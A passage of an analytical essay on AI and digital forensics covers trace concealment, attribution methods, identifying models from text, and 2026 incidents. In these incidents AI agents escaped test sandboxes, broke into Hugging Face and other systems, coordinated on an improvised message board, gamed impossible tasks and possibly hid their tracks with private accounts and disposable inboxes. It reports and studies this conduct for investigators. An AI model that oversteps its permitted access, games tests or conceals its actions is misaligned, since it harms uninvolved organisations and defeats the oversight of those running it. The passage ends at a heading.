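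A plausible reason for this concentration on pictures is that a photograph is a single file, and a forger who controls the file controls most of what an examiner can test. A sign-in to a company's network leaves records on several machines, some of them belonging to other people, so success with pictures is weak evidence of success with logs. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* moves beyond pictures by studying text planted to mislead an AI examiner, but there the AI belongs to the investigator, and the person planting the text may not need AI.

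### Scripts, errors and new traces

A sceptic could reply that ordinary programs automated much of this years ago. Besides the wiping tools, Schneider and colleagues found two papers on false digital alibis, including how someone could automate making them. The papers were written to persuade lawyers not to rely on digital evidence alone. Another study in the review found that techniques for hiding a user's activity on cloud machines can be highly effective when an examiner works from copies of those machines.

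This objection holds for standard jobs on familiar computers. It is weaker on unfamiliar ones, since a script handles only what its writer foresaw. In the data thefts that Anthropic describes, people gave agents a general goal, and the agents inspected the system, wrote and ran their own scripts, and kept trying until they had finished. Very often the person in charge didn't understand the system the agent was working on. If agents can adapt a theft to each victim, they can presumably adapt the clean-up too, though the reports contain far more detail about the theft.

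That ignorance also makes the model's errors more dangerous to the user. A beginner would not notice a log the model had overlooked, as an expert might, and could take bigger risks by trusting the model's report that everything was gone. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between actors' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so less skilled people can evidently do serious harm with AI. The score does not measure how much evidence the actors left behind.

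AI can also repeat an error or a habit on a large scale. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake local news sites in some 20 languages. The prompts required each article to have the same structure, an exact length and three or four internal links. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical pieces about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which separate newsrooms would not have done. The sites also shared one hosting set-up, which let investigators connect them to a single account.

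The strongest objection seems to be that using AI creates new evidence. To get help, people have to describe what they want, and agents that work over many sessions need written instructions. One actor, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, loaded the same master file into hundreds of sessions. The file stated the aims of a covert campaign and named the senior officials who would receive the work. A Chinese-speaking espionage group kept target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions in its agents' saved memory. Investigators of older operations would rarely have found records this complete. The developer's account records may also identify the user.

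Deletion software also leaves tool marks. Satter, Panta and colleagues (2026) note that on Android phones these can include evidence of the method chosen and the files targeted. An agent that deletes files may leave such marks on the computer, as well as a transcript that records the deletion.

How much this helps depends on who holds the new records. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, expect some attackers to move to models they run themselves, which no developer monitors. The researchers work for a company that sells network monitoring, so they have an interest in saying that developers' records won't be enough, but their point about self-hosted models is sound. The transcript of a self-hosted model exists only if the attacker's own harness keeps it, and the attacker can delete it.

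Stolen access can make misuse harder to attribute. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys for AI services, which mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. The developer still had records, but they pointed first to the wrong customer. People may also divide their work among several models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, in which case no single developer has a complete record of it.

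### Twenty traces

The last step of the argument, that easier concealment leads to fewer or more misleading traces, has the least direct support. The cases show that people ask for help with concealment and that some of them produce misleading material. Guru and colleagues also found that the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, although better detection may explain part of the rise. None of these findings compares the traces left by people who used AI with those left by people who did not.

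An experiment could compare concealment with and without AI. Participants would conceal the same staged incident, half of them with an AI model, and examiners who did not know which participants had used AI would try to reconstruct it. Freiling and Hösch's forgery experiments would be a good starting point. The net effect of AI in real cases would also depend on how much it helps examiners.

A simple calculation shows how thorough the concealment would have to be. Suppose an employee copies a client list to take to a competitor, leaving 20 traces on the laptop and the firm's servers, and then tries to remove them all, with or without AI. If each trace has the same probability *p* of being removed, independently of the others, all 20 disappear with probability *p*²⁰, and at least one survives with probability 1 − *p*²⁰. The values of *p* here are invented, since nobody has measured the real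 ones.

| Probability of removing each trace | Average number surviving | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 99% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |

Somebody who removes 80% of their traces is still almost certain to leave at least one. Even at 95%, the investigator has a better than even chance of finding a trace, though only about a one in four chance of finding two that can corroborate each other. These chances fall steeply between 95% and 99%. AI would therefore make the most difference by catching the last few traces that a tired or ignorant person overlooks, and much less by deleting the obvious ones. A surviving trace may also be of little use, since it might show that somebody copied the list on Thursday without showing who.

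Now suppose that one of the 20 traces is a record at an outside email company, which the employee used to send the list and whose systems the employee can't enter. The company might discard the record before anyone asks for it, or refuse to release it, so say the investigator has a 70% chance of getting it. The investigator finds nothing only if the other 19 traces are deleted and the request to the company fails. When *p* is 0.99, the probability of that is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.30, or about 25%, so the investigator has about a 75% chance of finding something instead of 18%. Better deletion can't push that chance below 70%, because it doesn't affect the company's record. To lower it further, the employee would need to break into the company or get at the record in some other way, which is usually harder.

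All these figures rest on a weak assumption, that each trace survives or disappears independently of the others. If the 20 traces are entries in one log, and one password is enough to delete it, they survive or disappear together. The chance that anything survives is then 1 − *p*, or 20%, 5% and 1% instead of 99%, 64% and 18%. Most real cases probably fall in between, with several groups of traces that each depend on one account or machine. An agent with administrator access could remove many of them at once, and so could a person with the same access and a script.

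Removing traces can also create new evidence, such as gaps or tool marks. Suppose each successful removal has a 2% chance of leaving a sign of tampering. At a *p* of 0.99, the chance that the investigator finds either an original trace or a sign of tampering then rises from 18% to about 45%.

The same errors may also recur across cases. A model that lacks information about a certain kind of record will tend to leave it out of its advice to every user, so an examiner who notices the omission in one case can check that kind of record first in the next. This advantage would last only until a new version of the model came out or the user asked a second model to check.

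An investigator estimating what evidence might have survived should therefore count how many separately controlled places held records, not how many entries there were. Twenty entries in a log that the employee could delete may be worth less than two records at companies whose systems the employee could not access.

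## Attributing the misuse of AI to a person or group

"Who did it?" can have several correct answers. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) illustrates this with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, an 84-year-old who doesn't know about the attack. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, is controlling her computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head, Sergey, recently had dinner with Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. They didn't talk about hacking, but Ivan complained about some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

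Lin distinguishes between the machine, the person who started the attack and the party ultimately responsible. The use of AI would raise further questions if, for example, George also paid for access to an AI model and had it write part of the attack software.

| Question | Answer in this story | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | A computer in Greece, acting through Karen's | Network logs, the computers themselves |
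| Which account? | George's account with the AI service | Sign-in and payment records |
| Which person? | George | Messages, witnesses, proof of who was at the keyboard |
| Which organisation? | Sergey's crime group | Orders, payments, shared equipment |
| Which state? | Possibly Russia | Intelligence, then a legal and political judgement |
| Which model? | The one that wrote the code | The provider's log, or a model file on a computer |
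| Which provider? | The company that ran the model | Network traffic, card payments |

An investigator can answer one of these questions correctly and get the next one wrong. An investigator who stopped at the machine would blame Karen, and one who stopped at George's passport would blame China. Even with all the facts, people could disagree about whether Ivan's complaint makes Russia responsible.

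Investigators usually trace an attack one step at a time. The attacked computer's logs contain Karen's network address, and a registry shows which internet provider manages that address. Investigators can then subpoena the provider for the subscriber's name. Lin warns that the provider may have kept the relevant logs only briefly, or may share one address among many customers. Even if the provider supplies a name, the subscriber's identity doesn't prove who was typing.

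### Rid and Buchanan's three levels

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the tactical level, analysts work out how the intruder got in and what the code did. On the operational level, they combine this with non-technical information and develop competing hypotheses about the operation and the kind of attacker behind it. On the strategic level, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why, and consider how to respond.

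Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the political one, because investigators can rarely infer a motive from code. For example, suppose investigators are 95% sure which account an attack came from, 90% sure that the account's owner was using it, 80% sure that the owner was working for a certain company, and 60% sure that a government had ordered the work. Each figure assumes that the earlier conclusions are correct. The probability that all four conclusions are correct is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 41%. Certainty about the account would raise it only to about 43%.

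To make much progress, the investigators would need evidence about the company and the government, which the attacked computer is unlikely to contain. Rid and Buchanan therefore emphasise what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources that an investigation can draw on. Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions at the US Defense Department, NASA and other institutions that came to light in 1998. Investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the digital traces. They also checked old overhead pictures of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. These other sources enabled them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

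Investigators can sometimes link technical traces to an organisation by identifying an individual. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced an attacker's nickname to a real name in registration data. The man's online photo albums included pictures of military hats and of a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this case convincing, though they report that leading security companies disagree about the value of such research.

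The most convincing public evidence in their cases came from attackers who made a mistake or did not consider what traces their methods would leave. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a request for technical help that included an email address containing his real name. Concealment takes time, so attempts at it may also indicate how skilled the attackers are and how much they fear getting caught.

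Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can gather enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. AI misuse may be a partial exception, because a developer may have the attackers' planning conversations, as some threat reports show.

### Confidence and standards of proof

US intelligence analysts distinguish between how probable a conclusion is and how well supported it is. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* lists the official terms for probability, which run from "almost no chance" through "roughly even chance" to "almost certainly". Confidence, which describes the support, can be low, moderate or high. The security company Sophos uses similar levels. It reserves high confidence for judgements based on good, consistent reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception, but says these may still be wrong.

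A judgment can rate high for confidence but not for probability, or the reverse. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. An analyst with one plausible but anonymous tip might think it likely that a certain group carried out an attack, but with low confidence. To avoid confusion, the official rules forbid analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. According to Dark Reading, people also debate whether the probability terms suit attribution, because attribution concerns past events. That objection seems weak, because an analyst can be just as unsure about the past as about the future.

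Governments seldom go into such detail in public. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, examined official attributions by several states and found that only a few included a level of confidence or likelihood.

The standard of proof in court depends on the type of case. In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a standard meant to prevent wrongful convictions even if it leads to more wrongful acquittals. "Clear and convincing" evidence is an intermediate standard, which the US Supreme Court required in *Addington v Texas* (1979) before a state could commit someone to a mental institution. Intelligence agencies can base an assessment on a source they will never reveal, whereas a defendant in court normally has the right to challenge the evidence.

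If an AI provider's records show that an account was used to draft the exact emails a fraudster later sent, the provider can close the account the same day under its terms of service. A victim who sues the account holder has to show that the holder, rather than a flatmate or a thief, probably wrote the emails. A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the holder wrote them, and the same records may not be enough.

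States face a similar question when they want to retaliate. Davis explains in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* that a state must attribute an operation before it can properly take countermeasures under customary international law. A state that makes a mistake could punish a country that another one had framed.

### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

In February 2018, malicious software that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website reportedly went down, which stopped people from printing their tickets, and Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, describes layers of false clues that pointed to China, Russia and North Korea as suspects.

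Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined the clues and found most of them weak. The software wiped files in much the same way as earlier programs by Lazarus, a group that researchers link to North Korea, but public reports had already described that method. It shared 18.5% of its code with a tool that a suspected Chinese group had used, but that tool was based on a program anyone could download for free. A function for making encryption keys matched one previously seen only in the work of another suspected Chinese group. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that it could not attribute the software unambiguously. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had already suggested on 14 February that the mixture of clues might be deliberate.

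One clue looked much stronger than the rest. The software used to build a program often leaves a small block of data in the finished file, listing the tools used. In the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer, this block was identical to one in an older Lazarus program. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Kaspersky found it in no other files in its database.

Kaspersky's researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible. However, the motive did not fit, and neither did some of what they found at an affected site in South Korea, so they checked the clue again. Their analysis on Securelist, the company's research site, explains that the block listed development tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only a 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the block from a Lazarus program.

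The researchers then found another copy of the software, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. According to its time stamp, the attackers had built it shortly after they hit the hotels in Pyeongchang. It lacked the original's one-hour delay before shutting computers down, and its block of build data looked genuine. The researchers think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge that data.

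Kaspersky's two accounts differ slightly on when the doubts began. On Securelist, the researchers write that the match felt like a false flag from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. They exposed the forgery by comparing the clue with the rest of the file. The forger had changed one part without making the others consistent with it, a difficulty also seen in Freiling and Hösch's experiments. The clue was obscure, but that did not help investigators. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told SecurityWeek that nobody was known to have used this kind of evidence for attribution before, yet the attackers predicted that someone would.

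Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the attackers. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

### How much is a clue worth if others can copy it?

Suppose ten groups could have carried out an attack, and investigators initially consider them equally likely. The odds that group A did it are 1 to 9. The investigators then find a stylistic clue, such as an unusual way of wording error messages. It appears in 80% of group A's programs but in only 2% of other groups' programs. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the clue favours group A, is 80 divided by 2, or 40. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

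new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 40 = 40/9

Odds of 40 to 9 correspond to a probability of 40/49, or about 82%.

Now suppose that imitation becomes so easy that the clue appears in 20% of other groups' programs. The likelihood ratio falls to 80 divided by 20, or 4. The new odds are 4 to 9, and the probability is 4/13, or about 31%, so group A is now probably innocent even though the clue is the same.

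More clues of the same kind may not help, because an imitator would probably copy them too. Suppose the investigators find two clues, each with the original 80% and 2% frequencies, and that the clues occur independently in programs without imitation. If nobody imitates group A, the likelihood ratio is 40 × 40, or 1,600, and the probability that group A carried out the attack is 99.4%. Suppose instead that imitation raises each clue's frequency in other groups' programs to 20%, which requires about 18% of those programs to be imitations. If every imitation contains both clues, the combined ratio is only about 3.5, and the probability falls to 28%.

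The second clue therefore makes group A slightly less likely to be responsible. Group A produces both features only 64% of the time, while the imitator produces them every time, so a closer match can point to imitation.

The calculation shows that investigators need to ask how often somebody else would have left the same clue. Its figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Rid and Buchanan might object to it, because they argue that no formula can automate attribution and warn that mathematical abstraction can conceal a lack of insight.

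Clues weaken most when an imitator can easily study and reproduce them. Examples include writing style, language settings, published code, the build data in Olympic Destroyer, and working hours. In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers, US prosecutors noted that the attackers' systems were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends in Shanghai, but an imitator could schedule activity to match those hours. AI probably makes the greatest difference to writing style, since a model can imitate a person or a dialect in seconds. Technical skill also becomes a weaker clue as more groups gain access to it.

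Records outside the imitator's control, such as a bank's record of who paid for a server, are harder to fake and lose much less weight as evidence. If a payment record has a likelihood ratio of 40 and is independent of the weakened stylistic clue, the two together give odds of 160 to 9, or a probability of about 95%.

Unpublished code also remains useful as evidence of authorship for as long as it stays secret. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because the two programs shared code that was not widely available. The link would have been much weaker if that code had leaked.

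### Can text identify the model that wrote it?

The same problem arises when investigators try to identify an AI model from its writing. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that this can be impossible even with unlimited text. The paper represents each model as the set of all texts it can produce, and applies a learning problem that E. Mark Gold formulated in 1967. An investigator sees texts from an unknown model one at a time, and every text the model can produce eventually appears. The investigator guesses the model after each text, and succeeds if the guesses eventually become correct and stay correct.

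An investigator may be unable to identify a model from its outputs if there are infinitely many possible models. Suppose that for every number *k* there is a model that can write only strings of up to *k* x's, and that another model can write strings of any length. If the investigator has seen "x", "xx" and "xxx", the source could be the model whose limit is three, one with a higher limit, or the unlimited model. Longer strings rule out only the models with lower limits, so infinitely many candidates always remain. Cebrian and colleagues show that adding probabilities does not solve this problem.

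Identifying the model is easier when the list of candidates is finite and each can produce a different set of texts. As texts accumulate, the investigator can eventually rule out every model except the right one and any that can produce everything it can and more. The investigator can then choose the most restricted of those that remain.

Real models don't differ so neatly, because with the right prompt most can produce almost any text. They differ in how likely they are to produce it. The paper's new result therefore concerns two models that can both write any string of x's, but with different probabilities:

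| Length *n* of the string | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ | 5/4 × 1/2ⁿ |
| Even | 3/2 × 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ |

No string rules out either model. If an adversary orders the strings, for example from shortest to longest, the investigator also can't see how often the model would naturally write each one. The sequence is then the same for both models, so no method can always guess correctly.

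This proof depends on the adversary arranging the strings. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the models could emerge if the strings appeared at their natural frequencies, and in their own example it would emerge quickly. Half of model 1's strings have an odd length, compared with five sixths of model 2's. If 20 randomly chosen strings include 10 of odd length, they are about 357 times as likely to have come from model 1. The paper's claim that failure with unlimited data guarantees failure with limited data is therefore wrong, because a small random sample can distinguish models that an endless list arranged by an adversary cannot.

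It is still realistic in some cases to assume an adversary. A propagandist might have a model write fifty versions of an article, then choose one, edit it by hand and publish it. Investigators would then have only a very small sample, which the propagandist had selected and altered.

Cebrian and colleagues also argue that there are too many candidate models. They used a catalogue that listed 359 language models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. Training a separate variant of each openly available model on each dataset would have produced more than 30,000 candidates, and this number had been doubling about every six months. But many of these variants may not exist, and it may be enough for an investigator to identify the original model behind a variant.

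Computing power is not much of an obstacle in a single case. By the paper's optimistic estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could test a text of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) against all known models in about 1.3 seconds. Testing everything that Americans generate with AI in a year would take about 200 years, but someone investigating a particular attack doesn't need to do that. A bigger problem is that many models are closed, so outsiders can't calculate how likely those models were to produce the text. That likelihood also depends on the prompt, which the investigator usually doesn't have.

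### What account records add

Even if investigators knew for certain which model was used, they would still have to find the user. Cebrian and colleagues cite survey estimates that 132 million US adults use generative AI every day, so identifying a popular model narrows the search very little.

Investigators can answer both questions much more directly from a provider's records. If the provider still has the conversation in which someone asked for the text, they don't have to infer the model from the style. The account may also lead them to a payment card or a network address. Cebrian and colleagues recommend auditable usage logs. They also discuss watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer builds into a model's output, but note that people may remove or fake them and that some developers won't use them.

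Investigators may still fail to get the record. They need to work out which provider to ask, and routine deletion may already have removed the conversation. If the user rewrote the text before publishing it, a search for the published version may find nothing. A court may well be less willing to order a search of every customer's conversations for a phrase than a search of one suspect's conversations, because the broader search affects far more people.

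An account record also has the same weakness as the internet subscription in Lin's story, because it identifies an account and not necessarily a person. But an AI account often contains far more about its user than an internet provider's log does. If someone asks a model to improve their CV and later to write a threatening letter, the provider may have the letter writer's name, employer and home town. Investigators would still need to check whether anyone else used the account.

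### Models on the user's own computer

When people run a downloaded model on their own computer, that computer may hold the only record of their prompts. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined the traces that three popular programs for running models locally leave on Windows and Linux. Murtuza entered the same ten prompts in each program, shut the computer down normally and searched a copy of its disk.

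One program had saved all ten prompts and all the replies, along with the times and the name of the model. Another had saved every prompt Murtuza typed but no replies, and its history left out prompts from other software. The remaining program left no prompts on the disk when Murtuza used it interactively. The computer's working memory might still have contained them, but only until the program closed or the computer shut down.

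The disk can also contain the model itself. Investigators can identify the exact model from its hash, which is far more reliable than judging from the style of a text. One of the programs also kept copies of documents that users had asked the model about, and these copies can remain after the user deletes the originals.

The tests used versions from August 2025, and later updates may have changed what the programs save. Murtuza assumed that investigators had full access to the computer and that the suspect had not used advanced anti-forensics. Murtuza suggests that choosing a program that leaves few traces may itself indicate technical skill or an awareness of forensics. This is weak evidence at best, because the program in question is also efficient and widely used, and most of its users presumably have nothing to hide.

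Where a model runs also affects when the evidence becomes useful. When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can search its records and find a user whom nobody suspected, but evidence on a personal computer usually helps only once investigators have a suspect, because they have to know whose computer to seize.

A seized computer makes it easier to identify the model. If the disk contains two model files, investigators may have only two candidates instead of 30,000. They can run both and calculate which was more likely to produce the text, especially if they have recovered the prompt.

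When someone runs a downloaded model on a rented server, the hosting company may have no record of the prompts, but it may have the customer's registration and payment details. Rid and Buchanan point out that rented equipment can give investigators access to such records, which may lead them to the customer's own computer. If a family shares that computer, even recovered prompts with exact times will not show who typed them, and investigators will have to find out who was at home at those times.

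## Attributing an incident caused by an autonomous agent

Finding the person who misused a model usually also reveals who wanted the harm. But an autonomous agent can do harm nobody asked for. In the Lyon case, the employee wanted a hotel room, and the agent released twelve rooms that a wholesaler was holding for another customer. An investigator could correctly identify the employee, the firm, the model and its developer without finding anyone who meant to release those rooms. The investigator therefore has to ask separately what caused the event, whether anyone intended it and who has to answer for it.

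### Cause, intent and responsibility

A common test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. In the Lyon case, many things pass this test, including the employee's request, the agent's sign-in, the firm's decision to let the agent work unsupervised and the old account that the wholesaler had left open. A list of causes shows what somebody could change to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't settle who was at fault.

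Intent is narrower, because people intend a result only if they act to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. The Lyon agent presumably released the rooms in order to book one, which would make the release an intended step in its plan. The employee intended only the booking. Knowledge is separate from intent, since an agent may write that an action is off limits and take it anyway, even if the harm serves no purpose in its plan.

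Whoever answers for an incident must explain it, repair the damage and accept any penalty. A model can't pay compensation, so this responsibility falls to the people and organisations that controlled it. The developer controls the training; the operator controls the tools, permissions and standing instructions; and the user controls the request. One organisation may have all three roles or share them with others, as several incidents from 2026 show.

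| Incident | Developer | Who set up the run | What people did or failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Ran tests without the usual safeguards, in an environment that did not hold the agents |
| Four break-ins during security tests | Anthropic | An outside partner built the tests | Connected the tests to the internet by mistake |
| Unauthorised actions in a British government test | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Deliberately allowed internet access, with safeguards off |
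| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Anthropic | Gave instructions that did not rule out submitting forms |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins in which Claude had been told, as part of a test, that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude meant to break into a system, but perhaps not a real one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic also identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The false instruction therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

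Responsibility was more divided in the British case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

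Blaming the model alone can also hide how much its set-up matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models break into infrastructure during security tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. If that result holds up, then although nobody intended the outcome, the operator's choices greatly affected the risk.

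### How two companies identified one intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole operation. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived computing environments. The agent appeared to run on a harness built for security research. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model was involved. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a freely downloadable one.

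Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement and described an attacker who was not bound by any usage policy. Nobody had sent the agents to attack Hugging Face, though it was natural to assume someone had. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on security tasks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and looked for information that would help them pass the tests.

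| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test and advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that an intruder has gained administrator access to a shared internal service | |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | |
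| 11–13 July | | Agents break into its systems |
| 16 July | | It announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored | It confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement | |

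The decisive alert concerned agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure six days after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI, this activity did not contribute to the break-in. OpenAI therefore traced the break-in partly because agents later did something else conspicuous.

While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. On 20 July, they found the Hugging Face credentials among those files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. If the staff had deleted the files to remove them from public view, they might have destroyed the link between the two investigations.

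According to OpenAI's report, the matching credentials made it only "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. That caution seems right, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials leaked on the public internet, and two unrelated intruders could in principle have held the same ones. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found two more matches, the same outside storage account and the hostname (the network name) of an internal OpenAI server. The account was also a fallible clue, because its login had leaked too. A hostname is more specific, but Olympic Destroyer showed that an attacker can plant even an obscure clue. The strongest evidence for the link was OpenAI's own records of the activity, which an outsider could not easily have planted.

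### Why neither company's records were enough

Hugging Face could see what the agents had done inside its systems. Its later technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox. But a log of actions does not necessarily identify the model behind them. The internal hostname may have meant little to anyone outside OpenAI, and OpenAI's report does not give the date of its discovery.

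The trail also ran through innocent parties. Agents had used the credentials of Hugging Face users, someone else's storage account, and a customer's rented workspace at the cloud company Modal. An investigator who blamed any of these parties would have made the same mistake as one who blamed the contractor in the Lyon case.

OpenAI had the transcripts, but it had launched tens of thousands of agents and had no particular reason to search their records for Hugging Face until the credentials turned up. It also needed Hugging Face to confirm its side of the events, because a transcript can show that an agent used a stolen login, but only the victim knows whether that login was part of the intrusion it was already investigating.

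The transcripts made it possible to identify the models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models. They come from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and worked on OpenAI's premises under agreed terms.

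They found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents built on discoveries that other agents had made in separate runs. No single transcript therefore contains the whole chain of causes, and the break-in at Hugging Face can't be attributed to any one agent.

The test itself was an earlier cause of the incident. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them work for longer. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agents for getting around obstacles in ways that OpenAI did not intend.

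### The earlier signals

By 17 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and had traced suspicious activity on the internal service to a security test. Hugging Face had publicly described an agent that seemed to come from security research. Yet OpenAI asked only whether its data was safe, and the report doesn't record anyone asking that day whether OpenAI's own agents might be responsible.

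Part of the explanation is that different people knew different facts. When staff dealt with the outage in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Divided knowledge can therefore cause attribution to fail within one company, just as it can between companies.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is a fair criticism of prevention, but it applies less clearly to attribution, because the Hugging Face break-in had not yet happened in May and June. The earlier signals became evidence about its cause only on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later, which is fast compared with most cyber investigations.

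OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though the people who made that estimate already knew what to look for.

### What public records showed about the Australian case

Outsiders can establish a good deal about an incident without access to transcripts or the victims' logs. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours studying activity that earlier reports had attributed to OpenAI agents. The activity affected Australian government sites and other organisations between March and September 2026. The researchers used only public data, including archived web pages, published reports from a website-scanning service and preserved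 posts in which agents asked for help.

The agents seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as finding Australian health and prescription statistics. When they could not get the data, they used outside services to get around the limits of their test environment. According to the records, they reached a test version of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website that was not meant for general use. As far as the researchers know, the data the agents obtained there was already public. Elsewhere, agents looked for files that might reveal non-public information, but the researchers found no evidence that they succeeded.

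Access to sensitive data could not be ruled out, because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) gives two examples. Some agents kept their searches out of public view by using private accounts with an analytics service. Agents also signed up for disposable email addresses, including one whose inbox was due to delete itself after 48 hours.

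The newspaper's headline overstates the evidence. The same article reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate. A human administrator made at least one of the deletions, removing an agent's request for prescription data that had been posted on a wiki in June. The researchers could read the request only because somebody had kept a copy. Treating every missing record as an agent's attempt to hide would have wrongly attributed this deletion to the agent.

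OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved "routine research tasks", and that its models often use government sites as authoritative sources. This is consistent with Asymmetric's account of how the tasks began, but it doesn't explain the private accounts or the temporary inboxes, and "most" and "so far" leave room for exceptions. OpenAI's transcripts would be the obvious place to look for the agents' reasons, and the affected organisations' server logs could show whether any sensitive data left their systems.

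### The false police tip

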